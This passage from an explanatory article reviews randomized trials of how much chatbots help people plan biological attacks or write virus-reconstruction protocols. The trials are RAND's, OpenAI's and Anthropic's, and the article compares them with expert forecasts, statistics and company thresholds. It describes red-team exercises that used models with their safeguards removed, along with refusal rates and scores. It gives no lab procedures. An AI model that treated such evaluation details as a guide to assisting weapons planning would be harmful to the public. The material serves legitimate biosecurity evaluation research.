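# Randomized trials of AI help for biology novices, and how they compare with expert predictions

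## What an uplift trial measures and which predictions it can test

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with help from an AI system than similar people do without it. In biology, the participants are often novices with little or no hands-on experience, and the AI systems are large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024, companies, governments and research groups have run such studies on written planning exercises, problems solved entirely at a computer (in silico work), and physical laboratory tasks (wet lab work).

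Interest in these trials comes mostly from a worry about misuse. The skills and equipment of ordinary biological research overlap heavily with those needed to make a dangerous pathogen, and part of society's protection has been that few people have the training. That protection weakens if a chatbot can stand in for an experienced colleague. If it can't, tight restrictions on what models tell people about biology burden students and scientists for little gain in safety. So it matters a good deal how much chatbots help, and whom they help.

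The meaning of "uplift" varies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) records several conflicting uses. For instance, the UK's AI safety institute ties the word to harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for gains between one version of a model and the next. Here it means the difference between people with AI help and similar people without it, which can be zero or negative.

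### Why test scores are not enough

A quick way to find out what a model knows about biology is to test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the experts in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems.

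Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that biology benchmarks are informative mainly when models fail them. A model that can't answer the questions probably adds little danger, but a high score might reflect either practical usefulness or only skill at exams. For some years companies could point to low scores as reassurance. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, and nothing definite has replaced that reassurance.

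A model's exam scores are likely to overstate how much it helps a novice in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the exam questions, in technical language and with the relevant facts already picked out. A novice whose experiment has failed doesn't know which facts are relevant, what to ask next, or whether the model's reply is wrong. Some questions are also artificial in a way that makes the model look more useful than it is. In one set, the model has to find an error inserted into a published protocol, but Ho and Berg observe that in real life a person could look up the correct version.

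Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from a mentor. Michael Polanyi described it with the phrase "We can know more than we can tell". Building on work by Harry Collins, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) describe weak, somatic and communal forms of it in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, such as a protocol step that seemed too obvious to mention. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, which a learner gets only by doing the task. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group of specialists who can do together what none of them could do alone. A model trained on a large amount of scientific writing might plausibly supply much of the weak kind. Typed answers seem less likely to supply the somatic kind, and multiple-choice tests generally don't measure it. Researchers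 disagree about how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, consider basic laboratory skills easy to acquire, while *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that risk assessments give tacit knowledge too little weight.

### How a trial runs

The direct way to measure uplift is to watch novices attempt a task. Organizers choose the task and define success before anyone starts. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, warn that if most people can finish the task without AI, the experiment will not find uplift even where it is occurring. If the task is so hard that almost nobody finishes it with or without AI, there are hardly any successes to compare.

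Researchers then recruit novices, which each study defines differently. For the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 participants, Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so biology undergraduates could still qualify. A computer then randomly assigns each recruit to one of two groups, called arms. The internet arm gets search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. The LLM arm gets the same resources plus the models. The trial compares the models with the internet because anyone who might misuse biology already has internet access, and the policy question is what models add to it.

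Keeping AI out of the internet arm takes effort because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, lists other ways AI help can reach this group: participants can use a chatbot at home or swap tips with someone from the other arm. The comparison group then gets some of the help it is supposed to lack, which tends to make uplift look smaller than it is.

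The people who score participants' work should not know which arm it came from. This is called blinding, and it keeps scorers' expectations from influencing close calls. Wet labs can do this quite strictly by coding the samples and shuffling those from different arms together before measuring them. Participants can't be blinded because they know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try. The main analysis counts everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, including dropouts. Otherwise, if discouraged people quit one arm more often than the other, the remaining participants in the two arms would no longer be comparable.

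Novices differ in dexterity, patience, schooling and other ways. Random assignment spreads those differences evenly across the arms on average, including those nobody thought to measure. If the LLM arm then does better by more than chance would readily produce, access to the models is the likely cause. A survey of students who do and don't use chatbots couldn't show this, because the more motivated students might be the ones who use them.

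An uplift trial measures the effect of *access* to LLMs. Some people in an LLM arm will barely use the models, or will ask poor questions and get poor answers. Getting the best help a model can give is a skill, which AI researchers call elicitation, so a trial's result depends on both the models and how well participants use them.

Randomization also leaves open several questions, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats as separate kinds of validity: whether the outcome reflects the ability that people care about, whether the result carries over to other people, tasks and models, and whether the study is large enough to support any conclusion. Even a flawless trial of undergraduates doing a harmless task with last summer's models is direct evidence only about those people, that task and those models. Applying the result more widely requires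 further argument. Models can also change during a trial, a problem for which Paskov and colleagues say earlier trials in medicine or economics offer little precedent. For similar reasons, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, advise against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer tasks and wet labs.

### Reading the numbers

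In a hypothetical trial with 100 novices in each arm, 10 succeed in the internet arm and 20 in the LLM arm.

The baseline, the success rate of novices without AI help, is 10%. The risk ratio is the success rate in the LLM arm divided by the success rate in the internet arm, which here is 20% divided by 10%, or 2. Statisticians use "risk" for the probability of any outcome, including a good one. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference between the arms, and a ratio below 1 means the LLM arm did worse.

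The odds ratio is the odds of success in the LLM arm divided by the odds in the internet arm, where the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds are 20 to 80 in the LLM arm, or 0.25, and 10 to 90 in the internet arm, or about 0.11, so the odds ratio is 2.25. This is close to the risk ratio of 2 because success is fairly rare in this example. If 75 people had succeeded in the LLM arm and 50 in the internet arm, the risk ratio would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 3. A reader who took the 3 to mean "three times as many succeeded" would then think the ratio was twice its real size.

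Another 200 novices would probably not produce exactly 20 and 10 successes again, because results vary by chance. A confidence interval expresses this variation as a range of effects compatible with the data. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. For the invented trial, the interval around the risk ratio runs from about 0.99 to 4.05, so the data are compatible with a fourfold gain and, just barely, with no gain. With ten people per arm and two successes against one, the risk ratio would still be 2, but the interval would run from about 0.2 to 19. Some studies instead report a credible interval, which comes from a Bayesian analysis that combines the data with starting assumptions. If those assumptions hold, the interval contains the true effect with a stated probability.

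Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose models raise success from 10% to 20%. With 100 people per arm, a standard two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this increase only about half the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 200 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which would lower the power of the trial with 100 people per arm to about 20%.

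So a finding of no significant difference in a small trial does not show that there is no difference. The interval shows which effects remain possible, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports state what a trial did and did not have the power to show.

### Baseline, effect and consequence

Well before the trials, experts had opinions about whether AI would help biology novices. The claim that "AI will help novices do dangerous biology" includes at least three predictions, and some could be right while others are wrong.

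A baseline prediction is about how many novices succeed without AI, which METR describes as a major point of disagreement before the 2025 laboratory trial. An effect prediction is about how much AI helps them. A consequence prediction is about how the added ability affects the world, usually expressed as the probability of a human-caused outbreak.

How much AI can help depends partly on the baseline, which is the success rate without AI. Someone who thinks laboratory skills are easy to pick up should predict a high baseline, which leaves less room for improvement. A predicted doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so an effect prediction is only clear if it comes with a baseline or the expected success rate in each arm.

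Which forecasters did better on the 2025 trial depends on whether one scores the completion rates they predicted or the ratio between the arms. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record in past forecasting tournaments) expected 8% of the internet arm and 16% of the LLM arm to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The superforecasters had predicted a doubling, and the trial found no gain, though it had too few successes to strictly rule a doubling out. The median virologist expected 30% and 40%, which were much further from the actual rates but imply a smaller ratio, closer to the trial's result.

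Predictions about consequences are harder to test, even when they are numerical. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A trial can help establish whether models have reached one of these capabilities, but not whether 1.5% is the right estimate, because the risk depends on who wants to cause harm, what materials they can get and how well anyone would contain the outbreak. A decade without such an epidemic would also barely favor one estimate over the other, since its probability would be about 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one. Someone could therefore badly overrate chatbots and still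 be right that an outbreak is unlikely.

A prediction about uplift can be checked only if it names the people, the task, the models and the comparison group, and gives a number or a range. It should also be recorded before the results are known, since almost any outcome looks predictable afterwards. Many well-known warnings don't meet these standards. Jefferson and colleagues cite Rob Carlson, an early leader in synthetic biology, who foresaw an "inevitable" "proliferation of skills". That warning doesn't specify how many people, which skills or by when, so in the invented trial it would fit both 20 successes against 10 and 11 against 10. The thresholds that decide how AI companies handle a risky model can also be vague. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many refer to increases in human capability without specifying whether the comparison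 group already has AI.

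## 2023 and 2024: early warnings and the first planning exercises

### What people predicted in 2023

Chan and colleagues trace the question of AI uplift in biology to a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four students, none with a technical background in the life sciences, spent an hour asking GPT-4, Bard and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chatbots named four candidate pathogens, outlined how someone might obtain them, and pointed to published protocols.

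The exercise had no comparison group, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it's hard to separate what the chatbots taught them from what they would have found anyway. The only evidence was what each group reported at the end of the hour, and nobody did any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues call their study a "qualitative classroom exercise" and concede that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process.

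They still made a bold forecast that once scientists had credibly identified a virus that could cause a pandemic, LLMs would make it accessible to a great many people, including some with little or no laboratory experience. They thought the chatbots fell short mainly because the public doesn't know which viruses would cause a pandemic, and only secondarily because of the models' own limits. The forecast therefore depends on a future discovery and includes no date or number. A trial can test its underlying assumption that a chatbot can make up for missing laboratory training. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), from the same month, is more cautious. It warns that LLMs "may lower the barriers" to misuse, which is compatible with almost any trial result.

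On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps toward a biological weapon depend on knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. He said AI models could already fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he extrapolated two to three years ahead and warned of a "substantial risk" that AI would by then supply every missing step, unless suitable guardrails were in place. He based this assessment on a six-month study with biosecurity experts, which he described to the senators only in outline.

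People dropped some of the forecast's qualifications as they repeated it. In the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Amodei's spoken version leaves out the condition about guardrails. In his opening remarks, Senator Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses that several of them had put the timeline at two years, and added that it might be shorter.

Amodei's forecast was for two to three years after the hearing, or July 2025 to July 2026, so a study of 2023 models can't refute it. A model's refusal to help an attacker wouldn't refute it either, because the forecast applies only if there are no working guardrails. One testable reading is that by mid-2026, people using a leading model without its safeguards would do much better at the difficult steps than people with the internet alone. That reading still leaves "much better" undefined, and Amodei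 gave no probability.

Scholars of past weapons programs held the opposing view. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists and concluded that the main barrier is know-how, more than information or equipment. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she describes a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s and staffed with leading virologists. The virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American scientists, who started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

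Some of her examples come from ordinary science. During the Cold War, Western scientists disbelieved Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire, a material used in lasers. Then a former Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the trick of greasing a thread with oil from human skin. The British team still needed about a year to match the results. Both sides can use this story as evidence, because a chatbot trained on the right text could explain the trick in one sentence, but a written explanation would not have replaced the year of practice.

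*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a later article by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes a Soviet production plant that received extensive protocols and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon. The plant's staff couldn't make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them, and the whole effort took five years.

One of her anecdotes should also make readers wary of quick expert opinions. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce a particular weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the stages one by one, he kept adding things the terrorists would have to know, and eventually decided it wasn't so simple. Former American scientists reacted the same way. In November 2023 she told the news site Semafor that people tend to imagine new technologies developing in a straight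 line and forget the difficulties their users face.

If the know-how view is right, novices should do poorly at hands-on work without LLMs and only a little better with them. The view implies much less about written plans. The five years and the two decades refer to mastering weapons work, so a novice who learned a routine laboratory technique in a few weeks would not refute it.

Amodei and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both thought that an attacker would lack expertise that can't be looked up. They disagreed about whether a language model could supply it, and in 2023 nobody had published a controlled comparison relevant to the question.

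### RAND's red-team exercise

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, ran the first such comparison, a red-team exercise in which researchers play the part of an adversary. A preliminary report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) showed only that models could generate worrying text, and left the practical effect to later research. Their final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, followed in January 2024.

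Twelve teams of three people each wrote a plan for a biological attack. RAND devised four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet plus a model identified as "LLM A", and one had the internet plus "LLM B". RAND assigned the teams at random. It didn't name the models, but said they dated from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

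RAND suggested that a team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew LLMs well. The exercise therefore tested whether a chatbot improves planning by a fairly capable small group, rather than by novices in the usual sense.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). They scored each plan on their own, met for two days to discuss disagreements, and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational ratings and took the square root to get a viability score. This formula penalizes lopsided plans because an attack needs both parts to work. One team with LLM A earned 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

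| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan in either arm scored near 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins.

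With only 12 teams, the exercise could have detected only a large effect. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but the published scores suggest that a true gain of that size would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the data are compatible with the models making plans considerably worse or raising the average score from 3.5 to about 4.3.

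Differences between teams probably mattered more than access to a model. RAND added three more teams, all with LLMs, to the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 plans. The third team had extensive experience with LLMs but none in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all. Its score is not clear evidence that the models helped, because its members relied mostly on careful reading of the academic literature. The score may also be inflated, because the team worked to a later schedule and only four experts rated its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

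Refusals also affected the result. LLM A declined many detailed questions, especially about biology, and most of its users went back to searching the web. One team said it "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more readily, but its users complained of slow and inconsistent answers and spent time checking them. Users' satisfaction with the model was a poor guide to their performance. The LLM B team in the first scenario was pleased with the help it got but received the lowest score of the 12 main teams.

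The exercise measured two commercial products with their safeguards attached, so it didn't test how much the underlying models would have helped without refusals, which was the subject of Amodei's written forecast. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of LLMs in summer 2023, but their comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. The low scores do show that access to a model wasn't enough to produce a sound plan under these conditions. However, the teams without models also produced poor plans, and the participants, the format or the difficulty of the task may explain the low scores. They list all three possibilities and acknowledge that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

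### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

In the same month, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional wet lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4.

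Participants worked alone for hours, rather than in teams for weeks. Each had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and the median participant finished in about three hours. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and scoring rubrics. Its graders, who didn't know whether a participant had used GPT-4, rated answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they included the key steps), completeness (whether they included the necessary details) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they found each task.

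| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty. It described the gain in accuracy as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

The two groups used different versions of GPT-4, so these gains don't prove that experts benefit more from AI than beginners. OpenAI gave the experts a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time struggling with its refusals. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI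 declined to draw firm conclusions from comparing the groups.

The completeness gains may simply reflect the length of chatbot answers. People copying from a long answer tend to include more details, while someone searching the web may read a detail and not write it down. OpenAI raised this possibility and couldn't rule it out.

Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected chiefly to OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction, which changed what counted as a significant result. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 comparisons will look significant even if there is no real effect. To guard against these false alarms when researchers make many comparisons, the correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, so if it counted all 50 comparisons, the threshold for each was 0.1%.

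OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction. Critics argued that this was the obvious test to run, because the study was meant to find out whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate.

The critics have the stronger case, though it is weaker than they supposed. Such a strict correction makes real effects very easy to miss. With 25 people per arm, an uncorrected one-sided test (which looks only for improvement) has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. For the same chance at a threshold of 0.1%, the gain would have to exceed 1.1 standard deviations, which is a huge effect for a few hours with a chatbot. OpenAI also remarked that in a warning system a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to use a less strict correction. However,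 OpenAI hadn't singled out total accuracy as its main outcome, and corrections are meant to guard against choosing the favorable measure after seeing the results. Naming one main outcome in advance would have avoided most of the dispute. GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat with written answers, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

To judge whether such a gain matters, OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, a level it thought might warrant concern. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was not reassured, because a real group could take much longer than these participants, work together and learn by trial and error. He added that if people fell short with GPT-4, that would be no evidence about how they would do with GPT-5. OpenAI largely accepted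 the general point and wrote that nobody yet knew how large an improvement in access to information would be dangerous.

### What the null results could contradict

Neither study could settle the disagreement of 2023. RAND's teams had weeks to work and still produced poor plans, which should have made people less confident that the chatbots of that year already turned small groups into competent attack planners. But hardly anyone had predicted that chatbots could already do this in a form that could be checked. Soice and colleagues had forecast wide access to a suitable agent once someone identified one, and Amodei had forecast what models might do from mid-2025.

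The two trials also left the know-how view untested, because it concerns what people can do in a laboratory and both trials scored documents. OpenAI observed that dangerous information was easier to find online than its staff had expected, while bioterrorism remained rare, and inferred that laboratory access or expertise was probably the real bottleneck. Mouton and colleagues likewise note that only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon. This rarity could equally well be explained by scarce know-how or by very few terrorists wanting such weapons, and neither trial helps to tell these explanations apart.

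Walsh argues that even "mild uplift" may overstate OpenAI's result, because the participants only had to find information, not make anything. That is a fair caution about the wording, but the study could also have understated how much a chatbot helps. Someone stuck in the middle of an experiment might need a chatbot more than someone writing an essay about it, and a study of written answers would miss that help.

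These results are also out of date because the models are old. OpenAI's standard GPT-4 dated from June 2023, and participants used it without web browsing or data analysis tools. Both studies provide some evidence about early chatbots but very little about today's models, which is why companies ran new trials in 2025 and 2026.

In October 2024, MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, still expected a lack of tacit knowledge, equipment and materials to hold back most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology. RAND then published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which differed sharply from its own 2024 finding. Using examples of what newer models could explain, Brent and McKelvey argued that these models were "already capable of guiding motivated users". Mouton and colleagues had cautioned that carrying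 out the laboratory work would probably be harder than planning it, and by the end of 2024 neither RAND nor OpenAI had published a trial in which novices did laboratory work.

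## Company trials of 2025 and 2026 and the thresholds set for them

Refusals by the models had made the 2024 studies harder to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic began publishing trials that largely avoided this problem by giving participants versions of its Claude models with the safeguards removed. The results appeared in system cards, the long technical reports that developers publish when they release a model.

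### Planning trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes two controlled trials. Participants had 12 hours, spread over two days, to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The internet arm had basic online resources, and the LLM arm also had Claude. Some participants were Anthropic employees and others came from Sepal, an outside contractor. Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

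Three months later Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with groups of 8 to 10 people from Sepal and a second contractor, Mercor. Participants had up to two days and could use Claude's research tools. The system card is vague about their qualifications, but Anthropic calls them novices and wanted to know how much Claude would help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

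| Model and participants | Internet arm | LLM arm | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside participants | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4, outside participants | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

The last column divides one average score by another, so it is not a risk ratio. A score of 63% means that a plan received 63% of the available credit, not that it had a 63% chance of working. Every plan in both arms had at least one critical failure, including one by an Anthropic employee that scored 91% in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial. If Anthropic had counted only workable plans, it would have reported 0% in both arms and no uplift. Partial credit lets researchers measure progress well short of success, but it's then hard to say how much a higher score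 would help an attacker.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the Claude 4 results as an update to RAND's null result and argues that models had become substantially better since 2023. That improvement probably explains part of the difference in results, but RAND's teams also had to deal with refusals.

The ratios also depend heavily on the rubric. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Deloitte updated its rubric for the next round, the figure for the same model fell to 1.53.

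### How Anthropic chose the thresholds

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required stricter safeguards for more capable models. A model needs "ASL-3" protections once it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons capable of mass harm. ASL-3 adds filters that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. It also adds tighter security against theft of the model.

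Before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, Anthropic pre-registered that an average score of 80% in an LLM arm would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. A score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. The two LLM arms scored 50% and 57%. Anthropic kept the model at the lower ASL-2 level but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

The same system card introduced a second pair of thresholds, expressed as ratios. An uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic attributes both figures to "further threat analysis" but doesn't publish the calculation. It says only that it used a probabilistic model to estimate how test results translate to the real world, and that it is unsure about those estimates.

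Any such calculation needs inputs that a planning trial can't supply. If one attempt in a thousand would succeed without AI, an uplift of 2.8 would raise that to about three in a thousand. Whether this is acceptable depends on predictions of how many groups would try and how many people a successful attack would kill, and on a value judgement about how much extra risk society should tolerate. The threshold could therefore be ten times too high or too low even if participants scored exactly as Anthropic expected.

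Anthropic derived the threshold ratios for a "real-world" trial, which would also test hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, but applied them to written plans. It reasoned that this was conservative because text-based trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks. However, the upper threshold of 5 was impossible to reach on the rubric. The internet arm scored 25%, so even perfect plans in the LLM arm would have produced a ratio of only 4. Real-world success rates may start near zero, which would leave plenty of room for a fivefold rise. Anthropic also listed an alternative threshold for Opus 4, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means an average score of 80%, as in the earlier trial, it corresponds to a ratio of 3.2.

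Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below all of these thresholds, including the one for acceptable risk. But Anthropic judged the ratio too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the journalist Perrigo described the launch as the policy's first real test.

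Ho and Berg ask whether the evaluations support this decision. The evaluations don't show that Opus 4 was dangerous, but they do support Anthropic's more modest claim that it could no longer be confident the model wasn't dangerous. Anthropic reports the averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those margins are standard deviations and each arm had nine people, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. Deloitte's specialists had also questioned the model at length and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, although the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

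### From novices to trained biologists

Anthropic had already decided to treat its strongest models as possibly dangerous in the hands of novices, so another novice trial was unlikely to change what it did. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists only question sets and tasks that the model performs by itself as tests for the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic had moved the human trial to its tests for the next level, ASL-4, which concerns substantial help for moderately resourced state programs.

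*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, as saying that AI might be more likely to help people with an advanced biology degree than people with no scientific background.

In the new trial, PhD-level experts had to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed the task and a rubric that included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol useless. Anthropic pre-registered two warning signs: an uplift of more than 2 in average score, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the group using an LLM. It called both thresholds highly conservative.

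| Model | Average score, LLM arm | Ratio to internet arm | Average critical failures, LLM arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first warning sign. Its ratio implies that the internet arm averaged about 0.339, and the uplift would have exceeded 2 if that average had been below 0.334. The arm had 11 people, so a score about six percentage points lower from just one of them would have put the ratio over the threshold. Little can therefore be concluded from which side of 2 the result fell on. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, because the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the Opus 4 groups had two. Anthropic says the extra time raised the internet arm's score as well.

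Anthropic ran the exercise again for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Twelve PhD-level biologists without weapons or defense expertise used the model, and six had only the internet. Participants had 16 hours over three days. The LLM arm averaged 0.64 and the internet arm 0.37, a ratio of about 1.7. Anthropic calls the LLM arm's protocols significantly better. Those protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best had two. No participant produced a complete protocol.

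Mythos Preview was less helpful than Opus 4.5 by the ratio of scores (1.7 against 1.97) but more helpful by the number of critical failures. A group using Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than Opus 4.5, averaged 6.6 critical failures, which is worse than Opus 4.5's result. These results do not show that Claude got worse at biology and then better, because with 10 or 12 people per group and different schedules, differences of this size could easily come from who took part.

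An average of 4.3 failures would have set off the second warning sign from the Opus 4.5 trial, which was any average below 4.5. By then, however, Anthropic had lowered the threshold to 1.8 because, it said, the task concerned a known, published protocol. It had also moved the trial from ASL-4, the level it tested for in the Opus 4.5 card, to "CB-1" in the Mythos Preview card. CB-1 is a category in Anthropic's revised policy that covers help with known weapons and roughly corresponds to the old ASL-3. Anthropic was already applying strong safeguards for that level, so the result could trigger few further measures.

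The lower threshold is defensible. If each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 would mean that about one protocol in 180 had none of them. An average of 1.8 would mean about one in seven, which is much closer to the point where people begin to produce protocols that might work. Anthropic had also warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might revise the thresholds. But it had pre-registered 4.5 and doesn't describe 1.8 as pre-registered, and the change made the threshold more lenient. Outsiders can learn little about what a company will do from a threshold it can change when its models get close.

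In five runs, Mythos Preview wrote the protocol by itself and averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. Five runs are very few, but they suggest that a doctorate added little to the written protocol. If so, a novice could use the model to get a protocol of roughly the same quality. These runs did not test whether a novice could notice the errors, let alone carry out the work.

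### The system cards of mid and late 2026

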